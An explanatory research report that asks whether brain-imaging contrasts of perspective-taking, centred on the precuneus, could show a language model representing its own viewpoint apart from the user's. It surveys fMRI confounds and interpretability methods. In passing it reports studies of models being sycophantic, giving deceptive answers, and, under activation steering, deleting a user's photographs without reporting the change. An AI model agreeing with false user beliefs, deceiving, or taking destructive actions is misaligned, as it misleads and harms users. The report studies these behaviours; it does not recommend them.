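# Can brain-imaging signatures of perspective-taking show that a language model separates its own viewpoint from the user's?

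## The question and the terms it needs

Perspective-taking is the ability to work out how a scene looks to someone else, or what they believe, without losing track of one's own view. To look for it in brain scans, neuroscientists typically have people judge a scene from their own viewpoint and then from another person's, and compare the brain activity. One region that responds differently in the two conditions is the precuneus, on the inner surface of the parietal lobe, towards the top and back of the head.

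A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, also has to deal with a viewpoint other than its own, most obviously its user's. Researchers can record everything such a model computes, so they could search those computations for a difference like the one in the precuneus. Would finding one show that the model represents its own viewpoint separately from the user's?

A user with the flu tells a language model that antibiotics will clear it up, and asks how many days to take the ones left over from last winter. When asked the medical question neutrally, the same model answers that antibiotics do not work against viruses. A good reply to the user draws on both the model's own answer and the user's mistake. If the model just replies "five days", the user's claim may have displaced the model's own answer, so that nothing inside the model favours that answer any more. Or the model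 may have represented both views and agreed with the user anyway. Researchers call the outward behaviour sycophancy (changing an answer to agree with what the user has said they believe). The reply is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires examining the model's internal workings.

### Three senses of "viewpoint"

This report separates three kinds of viewpoint because most overclaiming in this area starts when someone takes evidence about one as evidence about another.

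A spatial viewpoint is the place a person sees from. Two people facing each other across a table see different jars on the left, and a model with separate spatial viewpoints would represent how the jars are arranged from each side. Nobody in the flu chat is looking at anything, so this sense does not apply there.

A belief viewpoint is what a person or model treats as true. For example, a user may believe that antibiotics cure flu, while the model's own answer is that they don't. Separate representation here means that the model represents both judgments of the same sentence, and that either can change without the other. If changing the judgment attributed to the user always changed the model's own, there would be only one representation.

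Conversational role means whose message a text belongs to. The sentence about antibiotics belongs to the user's message whether the user meant it, was joking or was quoting someone else. A model represents roles separately only if its internal state for a sentence differs according to whose message the sentence is in, regardless of its content. A model could track perfectly who wrote what without representing what the user believes. It could also infer the false belief of a character in a novel, who has sent no message.

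### What a brain scan contrasts

Researchers use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to infer neural activity from measurements of blood oxygen. When neurons in a patch of tissue become more active, blood flow to the patch rises by more than the tissue's oxygen use. This lowers the share of haemoglobin without oxygen and raises the scanner's signal, as *Characterising the Diffusion Functional Signature of Negative BOLD With Interleaved TMS‐fMRI* explains. *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data* states that the signal mainly reflects the input arriving at a group of neurons, not their own firing. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025) report in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* that the signal and oxygen use can also move in opposite directions.

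The scanner divides the brain into voxels, small boxes a few millimetres across. For each voxel, analysts fit a regression that estimates how much the signal rises during each condition of the task. The contrast is one estimate minus the other, such as "other's viewpoint" minus "own viewpoint". Each participant then has a contrast image with one number per voxel. To combine participants, analysts typically enter these images into a one-sample t-test, as *Brain networks underlying the processing of sound symbolism related to softness perception* does for an unrelated topic. The test checks at every voxel whether the average difference across people is reliably above zero.

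Subtraction removes whatever the two conditions share, such as seeing the screen or pressing the button, and leaves every difference between them, including unintended ones. If judging from the other person's position is also harder, the contrast reflects effort as well as viewpoint.

The precuneus sits between the touch areas of the cortex in front of it and the visual areas behind. *The Temporal Lobe as a Symptomatogenic Zone in Medial Parietal Lobe Epilepsy* cites work in macaques that links the front of the precuneus to movement and touch, its middle to the frontal lobes and its back to vision. *Brain representations of space and time in episodic memory* lists attention to locations, spatial relations and the recall of personal events among the region's functions. Arora, Schurz and Perner (2017), in *Systematic Comparison of Brain Imaging Meta-Analyses of ToM with vPT*, add mental imagery,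 judgements about oneself, and both first-person and third-person perspective. Activity in the precuneus alone therefore does not show that a person was taking another's viewpoint.

Arora and colleagues also give a reason, from the human brain, to distinguish spatial viewpoints from belief viewpoints. They compared a brain map pooled from 14 studies of visual perspective-taking (216 participants) with maps from 73 studies of six kinds of mind-reading task, including stories about people with false beliefs. The visual tasks and the false-belief stories both activated the front part of the precuneus, but the visual tasks did not overlap with the core regions shared by all six mind-reading tasks. The lack of overlap is more interesting because the statistical threshold was lenient, which makes overlap easier to find, though 14 studies is not many. If seeing from another position and representing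 another person's beliefs rely on partly different brain regions in people, there is little reason to assume that the two abilities go together in a language model.

### Reference frames, and two levels of difficulty

A reference frame is a way of giving locations. *AlloEgo-VLM* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, gives the usual definitions of two kinds. An egocentric description starts from the observer, as in "the bag is on my left." An allocentric description relates objects to their surroundings independently of any observer, as in "the bag is beside the door."

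The term "allocentric" can blur the difference between taking another person's viewpoint and using a frame with no observer. *Allocentric Perceiver* (2026) classes a question about where a bag lies relative to a man in a photograph as allocentric, because the answer depends on which way the man faces and not on the camera. But "left" from the man's position is still egocentric. Someone who takes his viewpoint swaps one observer-centred frame for another and may never build an observer-free map. "Own viewpoint" and "other's viewpoint" are clearer terms for that swap, with "allocentric" kept for frames centred on objects.

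Psychologists also separate two levels of visual perspective-taking. Level 1 is judging whether someone can see a thing, and Level 2 is judging how it looks to them. *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (Prunty, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a numeral painted on the floor in tasks adapted from human studies. Judging whether a person in the room can see the numeral is Level 1, and can be done by tracing a line of sight. Judging whether the person sees a 6 or a 9 is Level 2, and takes something like mental rotation. Children manage Level 1 at around two years and Level 2 at around four or five, according to *The Neural Oscillatory Basis of Perspective‐Taking in Autistic and Non‐Autistic Adolescents*.

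The distinction is directly relevant to the precuneus. In the experiment, people count the objects an on-screen avatar can see, which Arora and colleagues class as a Level 1 task. Participants can in principle do this using geometry alone, without considering how anything looks to the avatar, although Arora and colleagues suspect that adults consider it anyway.

### Inside a language model

Today's language models are transformers, which cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through several layers, usually several dozen. In each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For example, at the word "it" in "clear it up", a head might bring in information from the earlier word "flu". A second component then transforms each token's vector separately. Both components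 add their results to the vector, which moves on to the next layer. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

A model's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes at each layer for each token. Researchers can read them exactly, whereas fMRI infers neural activity from changes in blood flow and oxygen. The same input also yields the same activations each time.

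A transformer processes a conversation as one long string of tokens. The chat template divides that string into messages and marks each as coming from the system (the operator's instructions), the user or the assistant (the model). In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) place the same text in an assistant, user or system message, so that only the marking changes. They use the term self-index for a difference in activations that marks a message as the model's own. A message counts as the model's own if the template assigns it to the assistant, even if the model didn't write it.

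Researchers have two main tools for studying activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a label off them. Write *h* for the activations at some layer and token. The probe computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in *h*, and *b* is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products and the constant, and converts the total into a probability. A total of 0 gives 0.5, a total of 2 gives about 0.88 and a total of −2 about 0.12. Training adjusts *w* and *b* on labelled examples, and the probe is then tested on whether it correctly labels examples not used in training. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) trained a probe of this form on every attention head of a seven-billion-parameter model. The input was a short story plus a statement, and the label was whether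 the statement was true according to the story's main character.

An activation edit goes further by intervening in the computation. The researcher pauses the model, changes some activations, then lets it continue and observes the effect on its output. The researcher may set the activations to zero, add a fixed vector, or replace them with values from a different input. Almost any damage makes a model worse at almost any task, so an edit needs a comparison. Before crediting a vector with a specific effect, Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, compared it with random vectors rescaled to disrupt the model's output by the same amount, to within 3%.

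### Three grades of evidence

With these tools a researcher can support claims of quite different strength about a viewpoint in a model.

The weakest claim is that a model's activations differ when the text concerns the model's own viewpoint rather than someone else's. A reliable difference is hard to find in brain scans because noise hides most effects. In a language model, however, replacing "I" with "she" always changes the activations, because it changes the input. A difference is informative only if it is larger than the one an irrelevant change of wording would make.

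A stronger claim is that the information is decodable, meaning that a probe recovers the label on new examples. In the flu chat, one probe might recover what the user believes and another the model's own answer, even on topics absent from their training data. That would show that the information is available for a researcher to extract, though the model itself may not use it.

The strongest claim is that the model uses the information, so that changing the information changes the model's behaviour in a predictable way. In the flu chat, editing the part of the model that carries the user's belief should change its answer to "what does this user think about antibiotics?" but not its own answer about antibiotics. That result would be convincing evidence for the claim.

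A claim that a model "used" information must also specify the behaviour, because the same information can affect one behaviour and not another. Ferrara added a vector associated with pain to the activations of several models, and a probe could distinguish the pain condition from a sadness condition with 98% to 100% accuracy. When one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and switching on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials in the pain condition, compared with 16% to 29% in the sadness condition. Yet when Ferrara asked that model whether anything had changed in it, it named pain in none of 2,880 trials.

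### Has anyone run the contrast on a model?

As of late 2026, no published study appears to have applied the avatar contrast, which compares one's own viewpoint with another's on the same scene, to a language model's activations. Several groups have borrowed a related contrast from the imaging literature, which subtracts activity during stories about an outdated photograph from activity during stories about a person with an outdated belief. Both kinds of story involve a mismatch with reality, but only the belief stories involve a mind.

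Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units*, ran this contrast on 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, with ten stories of each kind. They picked the 1% of units (single positions in the activation vectors) whose responses differed most between the two kinds of story, set them to zero and tested the models on false-belief reasoning. Scores fell no further than when they zeroed random units or the least responsive ones. Zeroing units picked with an arithmetic contrast lowered false-belief scores more than zeroing those picked with the belief contrast.

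Ten stories is a small sample, and Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) tried again with 1,400 items and 20 models in *On Emergent Social World Models*. This time, silencing the selected units hurt social reasoning slightly more than silencing the least active ones. In the models they checked further, silencing the selected units hurt entity tracking about as much as social reasoning. Entity tracking is the ability to keep track of where each object is in a story, which any false-belief puzzle requires but which doesn't itself involve reasoning about minds.

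The belief contrast can be weak. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) arranged a model's units on a simulated sheet of cortex. The units they identified with the belief contrast preferred belief stories (p < 0.001), but their score on a standard selectivity index was 0.15, compared with 1.39 for units that prefer sentences to nonsense words.

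*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence for something specifically social. It uses pairs of nearly identical problems with different right answers to estimate how much each neuron contributes to getting the answer right, rather than subtracting average activity. In six models, disabling the neurons that contributed most to one social task lowered accuracy on other social tasks by 7.9% and on language, formal and physical tasks by 2.0%. This is evidence that the models use these neurons for social reasoning in general. None of these four studies compares the model's own viewpoint with anyone else's.

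Two others come closer to that. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) gave models pairs of prompts that differed in whether "you" or "Bob" planned a theft, measured the distance between the resulting activations and trained the models to reduce it. Deceptive answers in a test scenario became much rarer, falling from 73.6% to about 17% in Mistral-7B. All three models could still report where Bob wrongly thought an object was, two of them without error and the largest 95% of the time. But the raw distance is hard to interpret as a measure of self against other, because it includes whatever difference the words "you" and "Bob" make by themselves.

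Ferrara separated out that share by measuring how far matched first-person and third-person sentences about pain pushed the activations along the pain vector, relative to painless sentences in the same grammatical person. First-person pain pushed them about twice as far in all three models. This score distinguished first-person from third-person pain sentences with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.86, where 0.5 is chance. For the painless sentences, where only the pronoun could help, the AUC was 0.58 to 0.63. So these models represent "my" pain and "her" pain differently, beyond the effect of the pronoun.

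But the "I" in those sentences is a narrator in a text, which is different from the model's own place in a conversation. When Ferrara aimed identical insults at the assistant, a coworker and the user, the results varied by layer. In Qwen2.5-32B, insults to the assistant registered most strongly in 15 of 64 layers. By the last layer in all three models, insults to the coworker and the user registered more strongly than those to the assistant.

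## Counting objects from one's own and from another's viewpoint

The avatar contrast comes from *Neural Correlates of First-Person Perspective as One Constituent of Human Self-Consciousness* (Vogeley et al., 2004) and involves only spatial viewpoint. Eleven men looked at computer-drawn rooms while lying in a scanner. Each room held an avatar and one, two or three red balls, and the men reported either how many balls the avatar could see or how many they could see themselves. Some balls could be behind the avatar, so the two answers could differ for the same picture. The rooms appeared either from ground level or from the air, so with the two questions there were four conditions.

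The men took 1095 milliseconds on average to answer for the avatar and 760 to answer for themselves. The precuneus was more active when they answered for the avatar, and the difference peaked at the coordinates (2, −60, 56), which is 2 millimetres to the right of, 60 behind and 56 above a landmark near the centre of the brain. Jääskeläinen and Kosonogov (2023), in *Perspective taking in the human brain*, list frontal areas on both sides, the cerebellum and parts of the left temporal, parietal and occipital lobes alongside the precuneus. They add that Kaiser and colleagues later confirmed the result with the same kind of task.

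So the precuneus responded more when the men took the avatar's viewpoint than when they took their own.

The opposite contrast, "own viewpoint minus other's viewpoint", also gave results, mainly in the medial prefrontal cortex, the superior temporal lobes and the posterior cingulate, which lies just below the precuneus. But most of this area lay in regions where the signal dropped below its resting level in all four conditions. If the signal in such a region falls by 2 units when a man counts for himself and by 3 when he counts for the avatar, the contrast is −2 − (−3) = +1. The region then appears on the map as an own-viewpoint area, although it was less active than at rest both times and its signal only fell less during the easier question, when he counted for himself.

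### Which viewpoint the precuneus marks

Readers who look up the region may well get the opposite impression, because the abstract of the standard review, *The precuneus* (Cavanna and Trimble, 2006), includes first-person perspective-taking among the region's functions and does not mention the third person. Later in the review, Cavanna and Trimble correctly list the avatar experiment as showing more activity for the other's viewpoint, and they call the findings on perspective-taking inconsistent.

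Of the four experiments in their own table that directly compare one's own perspective with another person's, three found more precuneus activity for the other person's. One was the avatar count. In another, by Ruby and Decety (2001), people imagined themselves or someone else performing an action. In the third, by Farrer and Frith (2002), people attributed a movement they could see either to themselves or to the experimenter. The fourth experiment, in which people read short stories, found more precuneus activity for one's own perspective.

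The first-person label also draws on several experiments, described by Cavanna and Trimble, in which people judged personality traits. The precuneus was more active when people thought about their own traits than when they thought about those of a neutral acquaintance. In one experiment, its activity was highest for oneself, lower for a best friend and lowest for a neutral person. This is good evidence that the region responds to thoughts about oneself. But judging whether one is stubborn is a different task from seeing a room from one's own position, and a summary that calls both "self-processing" makes it easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other.

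Imprecise anatomical terms add to the confusion, because the same stretch of cortex can be cited as evidence for either viewpoint. *Brain Functional Connectivity During First- and Third-Person Visual Imagery* (Pechenkova, Rachinskaya and colleagues, 2025) mentions an early unpublished avatar-counting study in which counting from one's own viewpoint was associated with activity in the "medial parietal" cortex. That term can cover both the precuneus and the posterior cingulate, whereas Cavanna and Trimble use a narrower boundary that excludes the posterior cingulate.

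Even inside the tighter boundary, the peaks are some way apart. The two from the story experiment lie 17 and 19 millimetres from the avatar peak, further forward and higher. The peak from Ruby and Decety's experiment is about 22 millimetres lower than the avatar peak. Cavanna and Trimble warn that papers do not all use the same coordinate system, so these distances are rough, but "the precuneus" may well refer to more than one area here.

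Cavanna and Trimble offer two explanations for the mixed results. The first comes from Ruby and Decety, who suggested that the brain imagines another person with the same resources it uses for itself, and has to build an especially vivid representation of the self to do so. The second is that both perspectives use mental imagery, which the precuneus supplies. On either account, the region does related work for both viewpoints but more for one of them, so the contrast would not show that the brain stores the two viewpoints separately.

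### Harder trials and smaller counts

The men took 44% longer to answer from the avatar's viewpoint. If a brain region works at a steady rate from the moment the picture appears until the man answers, it works longer on those trials, and because the scanner's signal changes slowly, the longer activity appears as a larger response. The region would then appear in the contrast between the two viewpoints even if it did the same thing for both questions.

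It is less clear whether effort explains the precuneus result. At rest the precuneus consumes about 35% more glucose than any other part of the cortex, according to Cavanna and Trimble, and its activity tends to fall when people start a demanding task. Harder trials should therefore lower its signal. Pechenkova and colleagues raise the same objection to explaining Ruby and Decety's result by effort. But the objection may not apply to the whole precuneus. *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking* (Schurz, Aichhorn and colleagues, 2013) cites resting scans in which activity in the upper part fluctuates together with activity in superior parietal and lateral prefrontal areas, which tend to be more active during difficult tasks. Activity in the lower part fluctuates with that of regions that are most active at rest. The avatar peak is fairly high in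 the precuneus, so effort remains a possible explanation.

The other confound is that the correct count was often smaller from the avatar's viewpoint than from the participant's own, and never larger, because the participant could see every ball and the avatar sometimes could not.

To see how much this gives away, take 36 imaginary rooms, 12 each with one, two and three balls. Suppose the avatar always sees at least one ball, and each possible number equally often. He then sees one ball in all 12 of the one-ball rooms, in 6 of the two-ball rooms and in 4 of the three-ball rooms, which makes 22. If each room appears once with each question, the right answers are:

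| Right answer | Own viewpoint | Other's viewpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ball | 12 | 22 |
| 2 balls | 12 | 10 |
| 3 balls | 12 | 4 |

A classifier given only the answer could identify which question the participant was answering in 64% of trials, where guessing would give 50%, even though it has no information about who was looking from where. Its best rule is to choose "other's viewpoint" when the answer is 1 and "own viewpoint" otherwise, which is right on 22 + 12 + 12 = 46 of the 72 trials. A brain region that responds to the number of things a person is counting would separate the conditions in the same way. So would a linear probe on a language model that answered these questions, and the probe could also use the difference between the words "he" and "you".

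This problem is hard to fix within a counting task. If the experimenter keeps only the rooms where the avatar sees every ball, the answers match, but a participant who ignored the avatar would also get them right. The experimenter could instead compare trials that have the same answer but use different rooms, such as a room where the avatar sees two of three balls and a room where the participant sees two of two. But then the number of balls on the screen differs. Whenever the participant sees every ball and the avatar sees fewer, the two conditions must differ in either the picture or the answer.

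Questions about left and right avoid the problem because both viewers can see every object, and the experimenter can make "left" the correct answer equally often for each. Several groups have run such experiments, and their results for the precuneus are not encouraging.

### Fourteen experiments pooled

Schurz and colleagues collected 14 brain-imaging studies of visual perspective-taking, which Arora and colleagues reused four years later. Three used Level 1 tasks like the avatar count. Five used Level 2 tasks, in which the avatar can see every object. In one of these, the avatar faces the participant with two objects between them, and the participant says whether the raised object is on the avatar's left or right. In the other six studies, people imagined moving to a new position around an object or a set of objects, usually without an avatar.

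Meta-analyses like this one typically work from the coordinates that each paper reports. The software rebuilds an approximate map for each study, in which the effect fades with distance from the reported peaks, and then finds where the maps agree, giving more weight to more precise studies. In the pooled map, the precuneus cluster had 187 voxels, while the largest cluster, in the left lateral prefrontal cortex, had 1,054. Schurz and colleagues note that other researchers link the prefrontal area to suppressing an irrelevant response, such as one's own view when the question is about somebody else's. This fits the suspicion that much of the contrast reflects effort.

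They then laid this map over one pooled from 25 studies of false-belief stories, with 419 participants. The two maps overlapped mainly in the precuneus, with smaller patches in the left temporo-parietal junction (where the temporal and parietal lobes meet) and the left occipital lobe. The precuneus overlap peaked at (0, −53, 52), about 8 millimetres from the avatar peak.

Schurz and colleagues checked whether each study had reported a peak within 20 millimetres of that spot, to find out which ones had produced the overlap. All three Level 1 studies and three of the six studies of imagined movement had reported one, but none of the five Level 2 studies had.

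They had expected the Level 2 tasks to activate the precuneus as well. If the region produces a mental image of how things look to someone else, a Level 2 task should use it. Arora and colleagues, whose paper shares two authors with the earlier one, write that the two levels show "no observable difference" in these data. That is hard to reconcile with the precuneus results, since all three Level 1 studies reported a peak there and none of the five Level 2 studies did. Randomly shuffling the level labels among the eight studies would produce this split one time in 56. That probability makes the pattern look somewhat stronger than it is, because two of the three Level 1 studies used the same counting task and nobody had predicted the result. A missing peak may also mean only that a small study missed a real effect.

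Still, the pattern fits the count confound well. The tasks that activated the precuneus most consistently require the participant to leave out objects that the other person can't see, and the activation is missing in tasks where both see everything. *Neural correlates involved in perspective-taking in early childhood* describes a later experiment, by Schurz and colleagues in 2015, that also fits the confound. People looked at an avatar in a room with dots on the walls, in trials designed to make them take his viewpoint spontaneously. The lower part of the precuneus was more active than in control trials, especially when the dots were behind him. This may be a response to the mismatch between what the participant and the avatar can see, which would be a real social signal, or to having dots on the screen that don't belong in his count.

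Arora and colleagues then compared the visual tasks with each kind of mind-reading task separately. Besides the false-belief stories, two kinds overlapped with the visual tasks in the front of the precuneus. In one, people judged whether a word like "nervous" could describe a person, and in the other, they predicted what a cartoon character would do next, such as a prisoner who has just broken the bars of his window. The visual tasks did not overlap in the precuneus with tasks in which people read an emotion from a photograph of someone's eyes, watched triangles move as if they were alive, or played a game against a human opponent.

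The prisoner is the most informative case. To guess his next move, a participant needs to know that he wants to escape, but the story doesn't require the two of them to see anything differently. The precuneus can therefore be active without a conflict between viewpoints. Arora and colleagues conclude that the precuneus helps people imagine someone's perspective, whether or not it differs from their own.

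They also point out a weakness in this account. Most of the false-belief studies used stories about an outdated photograph as the control. If Julia wrongly believes that the ice cream van is at the lake, the reader may need to picture the van there. But a reader who answers a question about Julia's old photograph of the van has to picture it just as much, so the imagery should cancel out. They answer that the precuneus is involved only when the image represents somebody's perspective, and that a photograph can count as a mere object. This answer saves the account but assumes its conclusion, because it defines the imagery as perspective imagery.

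The left temporo-parietal junction is a better candidate for a signature of conflict between viewpoints. Schurz and colleagues describe an experiment with stories about a signpost that children have turned to point the wrong way. The sign indicates that the monastery is by the golf course, but the reader knows that it is in the woods. The region responded as strongly to the misleading sign as to a person's false belief, and less to the outdated photograph. It may respond to a conflict between two versions of the facts. But a signpost has no mind, so detecting such a conflict would not show that the brain is representing another person.

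The absence of overlap with the shared core is clearer than any of these partial overlaps. The core consists of the temporo-parietal junction on both sides and the medial prefrontal cortex. Arora and colleagues had expected the visual tasks to activate at least the left part of it, because seeing is a mental state. When the tasks did not, they proposed the narrower name of a network for beliefs and desires, which people use to predict and explain what others do. On that reading, someone can work out what an avatar sees without using the brain regions involved in working out what he thinks.

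### Tasks with nothing to count

Ruby and Decety's experiment used no balls, so the count confound cannot explain its result. They used positron emission tomography, an older method that tracks blood flow with a radioactive tracer. The precuneus and parts of the medial prefrontal and lateral parietal cortex were more active when people imagined someone else performing an action than when they imagined doing it themselves.

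Pechenkova and colleagues ran the study closest to a replication. They asked 26 people to lie with their eyes closed and imagine playing tennis or walking around their home. In some sessions participants imagined this through their own eyes, and in others they imagined watching themselves from outside, as if in a film. Each session alternated 16 seconds of imagining with 16 seconds of rest.

Brain activity did not differ significantly between the two viewpoints in any region, for either task or for both together. The only difference was in how closely activity in certain regions rose and fell together. Three such connections, between early visual areas and the left temporal lobe, were stronger when participants took their own viewpoint, but this result only just reached significance (p = 0.045).

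A cluster that included the precuneus was more active during imagining than at rest, and another was more active when people imagined the walk around the house than when they imagined tennis. Parts of the region therefore responded to imagining and to what was imagined, but the scans detected no effect of the viewpoint people imagined it from.

Difficulty may explain why this result differs from Ruby and Decety's. Ten of the 26 participants found their own viewpoint easier, seven found it harder, and the rest said that it depended on the task or made no difference. Without a consistent difference in effort between the conditions, there may have been little difference in brain activity to detect. The null result is also uncertain because the study may have been too small, as the authors say, and they could not check what participants were imagining. Watching oneself from outside is also a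 different task from imagining what another person does.

Ge and Han (2008), in *Distinct Neurocognitive Strategies for Comprehensions of Human and Artificial Intelligence*, give the best evidence that the precuneus does more than process geometry. They showed 14 people a queue of three figures in red or blue hats. The participants named either the colour of the middle figure's hat or the colour of the hat he could see in front of him. Another 14 people saw the hats on rods, with a camera on the middle rod connected to a computer, and named the colour the camera would photograph. The lines of sight were the same in both versions, and neither version required counting because the answer was always one of two colours.

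Working out what the man could see activated the precuneus, within about a centimetre of the avatar peak on the right side. Working out what the camera would shoot increased activity in the visual cortex but did not activate the precuneus. A direct comparison of the two groups gave p = 0.03.

If that result is sound, people do something extra when the viewer is a person, even though tracing a line would be enough. But the comparison favoured the group that saw people. Ge and Han measured both groups at the spot where the precuneus response had peaked in that group alone. A signal peaks where it does partly because of noise, so measuring there exaggerates that group's response. With 14 people per group and a p-value of 0.03, a modest exaggeration could account for the difference.

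### When the other's viewpoint leaks into one's own

Subtraction also assumes that people don't process the other viewpoint when they answer for themselves, but some evidence suggests they do. Arora and colleagues cite experiments by Samson and colleagues in which people took longer to report how many dots they could see when an avatar in the picture could see a different number. If people work out the avatar's count without being asked, the own-viewpoint condition includes some of the perspective-taking activity that the contrast is meant to isolate, and the subtraction removes it.

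Researchers disagree about what causes the delay. Santiesteban and colleagues replaced the avatar with an arrow and found the same delay, which suggests that anything that points will draw attention to one side of the room. Furlanetto and colleagues put goggles on the avatar and found the delay with transparent goggles but not with opaque ones. If the avatar only directed attention as an arrow does, both kinds of goggles should have produced the delay, so this result favours the view that people represent what the avatar sees. Another group blocked the avatar's line of sight with barriers and got results that didn't fit spontaneous perspective-taking.

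Recordings from inside the skull show how much the two conditions share. In *The brain dynamics of visuospatial perspective-taking captured by intracranial EEG* (2024), Gunia and co-authors recorded from 30 patients who had electrodes in their brains for epilepsy treatment. Such electrodes measure electrical activity directly and track it over fractions of a second, which fMRI cannot do. The patients judged whether a target was on the left or right, from their own viewpoint or an imagined one.

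Some sites responded specifically to one viewpoint, and more of the brain responded specifically to the imagined viewpoint than to the patients' own. Responses common to both began earlier and lasted longer. The two kinds of judgement are therefore partly separate anatomically but share much of their processing. The temporo-parietal junction responded strongly to both viewpoints, and more strongly to the imagined one. Gunia and co-authors suspected that patients were constantly comparing the two viewpoints, whichever one the question was about.

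Gunia, Kalina and colleagues (2026) tested that idea in a follow-up, *The behavioral evidence of processing congruences and incongruences*, which analysed answers from 26 of the patients but no new brain data. Each picture showed a round arena, seen from eye level or from above, with a red target on the floor and a green landmark on the wall. For the imagined viewpoint, patients pictured themselves at the landmark, facing the centre. The target was on the same side, left or right, from both viewpoints in half of the 256 trials, and on opposite sides in the other half.

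Patients' error rate was 5.6 percentage points higher when the two viewpoints disagreed, averaged over both kinds of question. The effect also appeared when they answered from their own viewpoint, even though those questions came in separate blocks and gave them no reason to think about the landmark. The landmark was three green bars, so there was no human figure to prompt them to consider another viewpoint.

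Disagreement affected reaction times less consistently. It slowed patients down by about 90 milliseconds when they judged from the imagined viewpoint, but sped them up by about 40 milliseconds when they judged from their own. The faster answers may have been hasty, so the extra errors on those trials are weaker evidence of a conflict between viewpoints than they seem. The two kinds of trial also differed in how far the target was from each position, which could have had its own effect.

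The left-right design solves the count confound, but the two viewpoints still differ in difficulty. The patients were as accurate from the imagined viewpoint as from their own but took about 290 milliseconds longer. Taking another viewpoint may be inherently slower, in which case no choice of pictures will remove the difference, and the experimenter has to measure it and allow for it in the analysis.

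### Reverse inference

Reverse inference means inferring a mental process from activity in a brain region. For example, perspective tasks activate the precuneus, so a researcher might see activity there and conclude that the person in the scanner is taking a perspective. Jääskeläinen and Kosonogov, citing Poldrack, warn against this inference when they interpret experiments in which people watched films from different perspectives.

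The trouble is easiest to see in Bayes' rule. Write *A* for activity in the precuneus and *T* for taking another person's spatial viewpoint. Then

$$P(T \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid T)\,P(T)}{P(A \mid T)\,P(T) + P(A \mid \text{not } T)\,P(\text{not } T)}$$

Imaging experiments mostly estimate *P(A | T)*, how often the task produces the activity. In the studies that Schurz and colleagues checked, the figure was 6 out of 14, or 43%. The inference from activity to task depends just as much on *P(A | not T)*, how often the region is active during other tasks. Suppose that before the scan there is a 50% chance that the person is taking another's viewpoint. If only 5% of other tasks activate the precuneus, seeing it active raises that probability to 90%. If 30% of them do, the probability rises only to 59%. If other tasks activate the region as often as perspective-taking does, the probability stays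 at 50%. The 5% and 30% are made up, but the experiments that Cavanna and Trimble collected make the low figure implausible.

In one study, the precuneus was more active when people mentally tracked some of the bouncing balls in a display, keeping their eyes still, than when they merely watched. This complicates the interpretation of the avatar experiment, because picking out the balls the avatar can see also requires attending to some balls and ignoring others. The precuneus was also active when people changed the rule by which they sorted cards, rotated a pattern in their heads, or recalled which words they had learned as a pair, and when music students followed the alto part in a piece instead of the harmony as a whole. It also responds to signals from the body.

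Mental rotation is a particular problem because people can use it instead of perspective-taking. To work out what is on the left from the far side of a table, a person can imagine either walking round the table or turning it, and both give the right answer. *Distinct Neural Dynamics of Spatial Transformations* (2026) compared the two strategies in a small group. Imagining the objects turning was associated with activity over the back of the head, while imagining oneself in a new position was associated with more central and frontal activity. Pointing to places in front differed from pointing to places behind only when people imagined moving themselves. The two strategies can therefore be told apart by comparing them directly, but not by a contrast with one's own viewpoint, which would pick up either.

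A reverse inference is stronger if interfering with the brain region changes the behaviour. The same kind of test in a language model distinguishes information the model uses from information that can merely be decoded from it. There is some evidence of this kind for the temporo-parietal junction, where Jääskeläinen and Kosonogov report that weak electrical stimulation affected visual perspective-taking. Strokes and accidents rarely damage the precuneus, so there are few patients in whom to study what people lose without it. In an experiment that Cavanna and Trimble describe, magnetic pulses over the medial parietal cortex made people less efficient at recalling judgements about their own character, compared with judgements about other people's. This links the area to thinking about oneself, but doesn't establish whether people need it to count the balls an avatar can see.

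## How the precuneus signal depends on the body

People normally see the world from where they feel their body to be. Imagining the view from across the room separates that viewpoint from the body's felt location, so a contrast between one's own viewpoint and another's may partly measure a change in how people experience their body. The avatar experiment varied only the question and the camera angle, so it can't show how much of the precuneus response comes from that change.

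In *Understanding the neural bases of bodily self-consciousness*, Dary and Lopez (2023) distinguish four experiences that make up the bodily sense of self: being located somewhere (usually inside one's body), owning that body, controlling its movements, and perceiving the world from an egocentric perspective. Only the last is a spatial viewpoint. The four usually occur together, but illusions and electrical stimulation of the brain can change some without affecting others.

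### Seeing one's own back

Iriye and St. Jacques (2025), in *An embodied perspective*, used an illusion to independently vary what people saw and what they felt. They analysed data from 24 young adults, who wore a virtual-reality headset showing live video of the room they were standing in. The camera was either on the headset, which gave an in-body view, or on a tripod a metre behind them at eye level, which gave an out-of-body view that included their back. Both viewpoints belonged to the participant, so the study did not compare a person's own viewpoint with someone else's.

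Before the live video began, participants watched a one-minute recording of a paintbrush while the experimenter brushed their real torso, arms and legs. In the in-body recording, the brush stroked the participant's own body. In the out-of-body recording, it stroked empty air below the camera, as if an invisible body were standing there.

The illusion depends on timing. When people see and feel each stroke at the same moment, they tend to feel a single touch where they see the brush, and the body in that place, visible or not, then feels like theirs. When the strokes they see and feel are out of step, this sense of ownership weakens. Iriye and St. Jacques use "embodiment" for the combined feeling of owning a body and being located in it.

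Participants rated statements such as "It felt as if the body I saw was my body" from −3 to 3. With the in-body view, the average was 1.31 when the touch was in step and −0.42 when it was out of step. With the out-of-body view, the averages were 0.65 and −0.24.

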